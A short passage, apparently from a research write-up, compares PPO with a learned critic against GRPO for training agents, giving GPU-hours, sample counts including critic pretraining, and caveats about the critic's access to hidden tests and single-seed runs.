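PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the estimated computation, 91 GPU-hours against 342. With 2,048 attempts, GRPO matched PPO using 18–29% less computation. A critic is therefore worth using when attempts are scarce or slow, but adds unnecessary computation when a team can run very large batches.

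Pretraining the critic took another 250 updates on 64 attempts each, or up to 16,000 attempts. The 200-update run with batches of 128 used 25,600, bringing PPO's total to at most 41,600. GRPO needed 102,400 to match PPO, so the critic saved samples even counting its pretraining.

This experiment may overstate the critic's benefit, because the critic had access to the hidden tests and the target state, which many real tasks don't provide, and each agent setting had only one training seed. Zhou and colleagues' EasyPPO results on multi-turn search don't resolve this uncertainty, because they compare a repaired critic with other critics.
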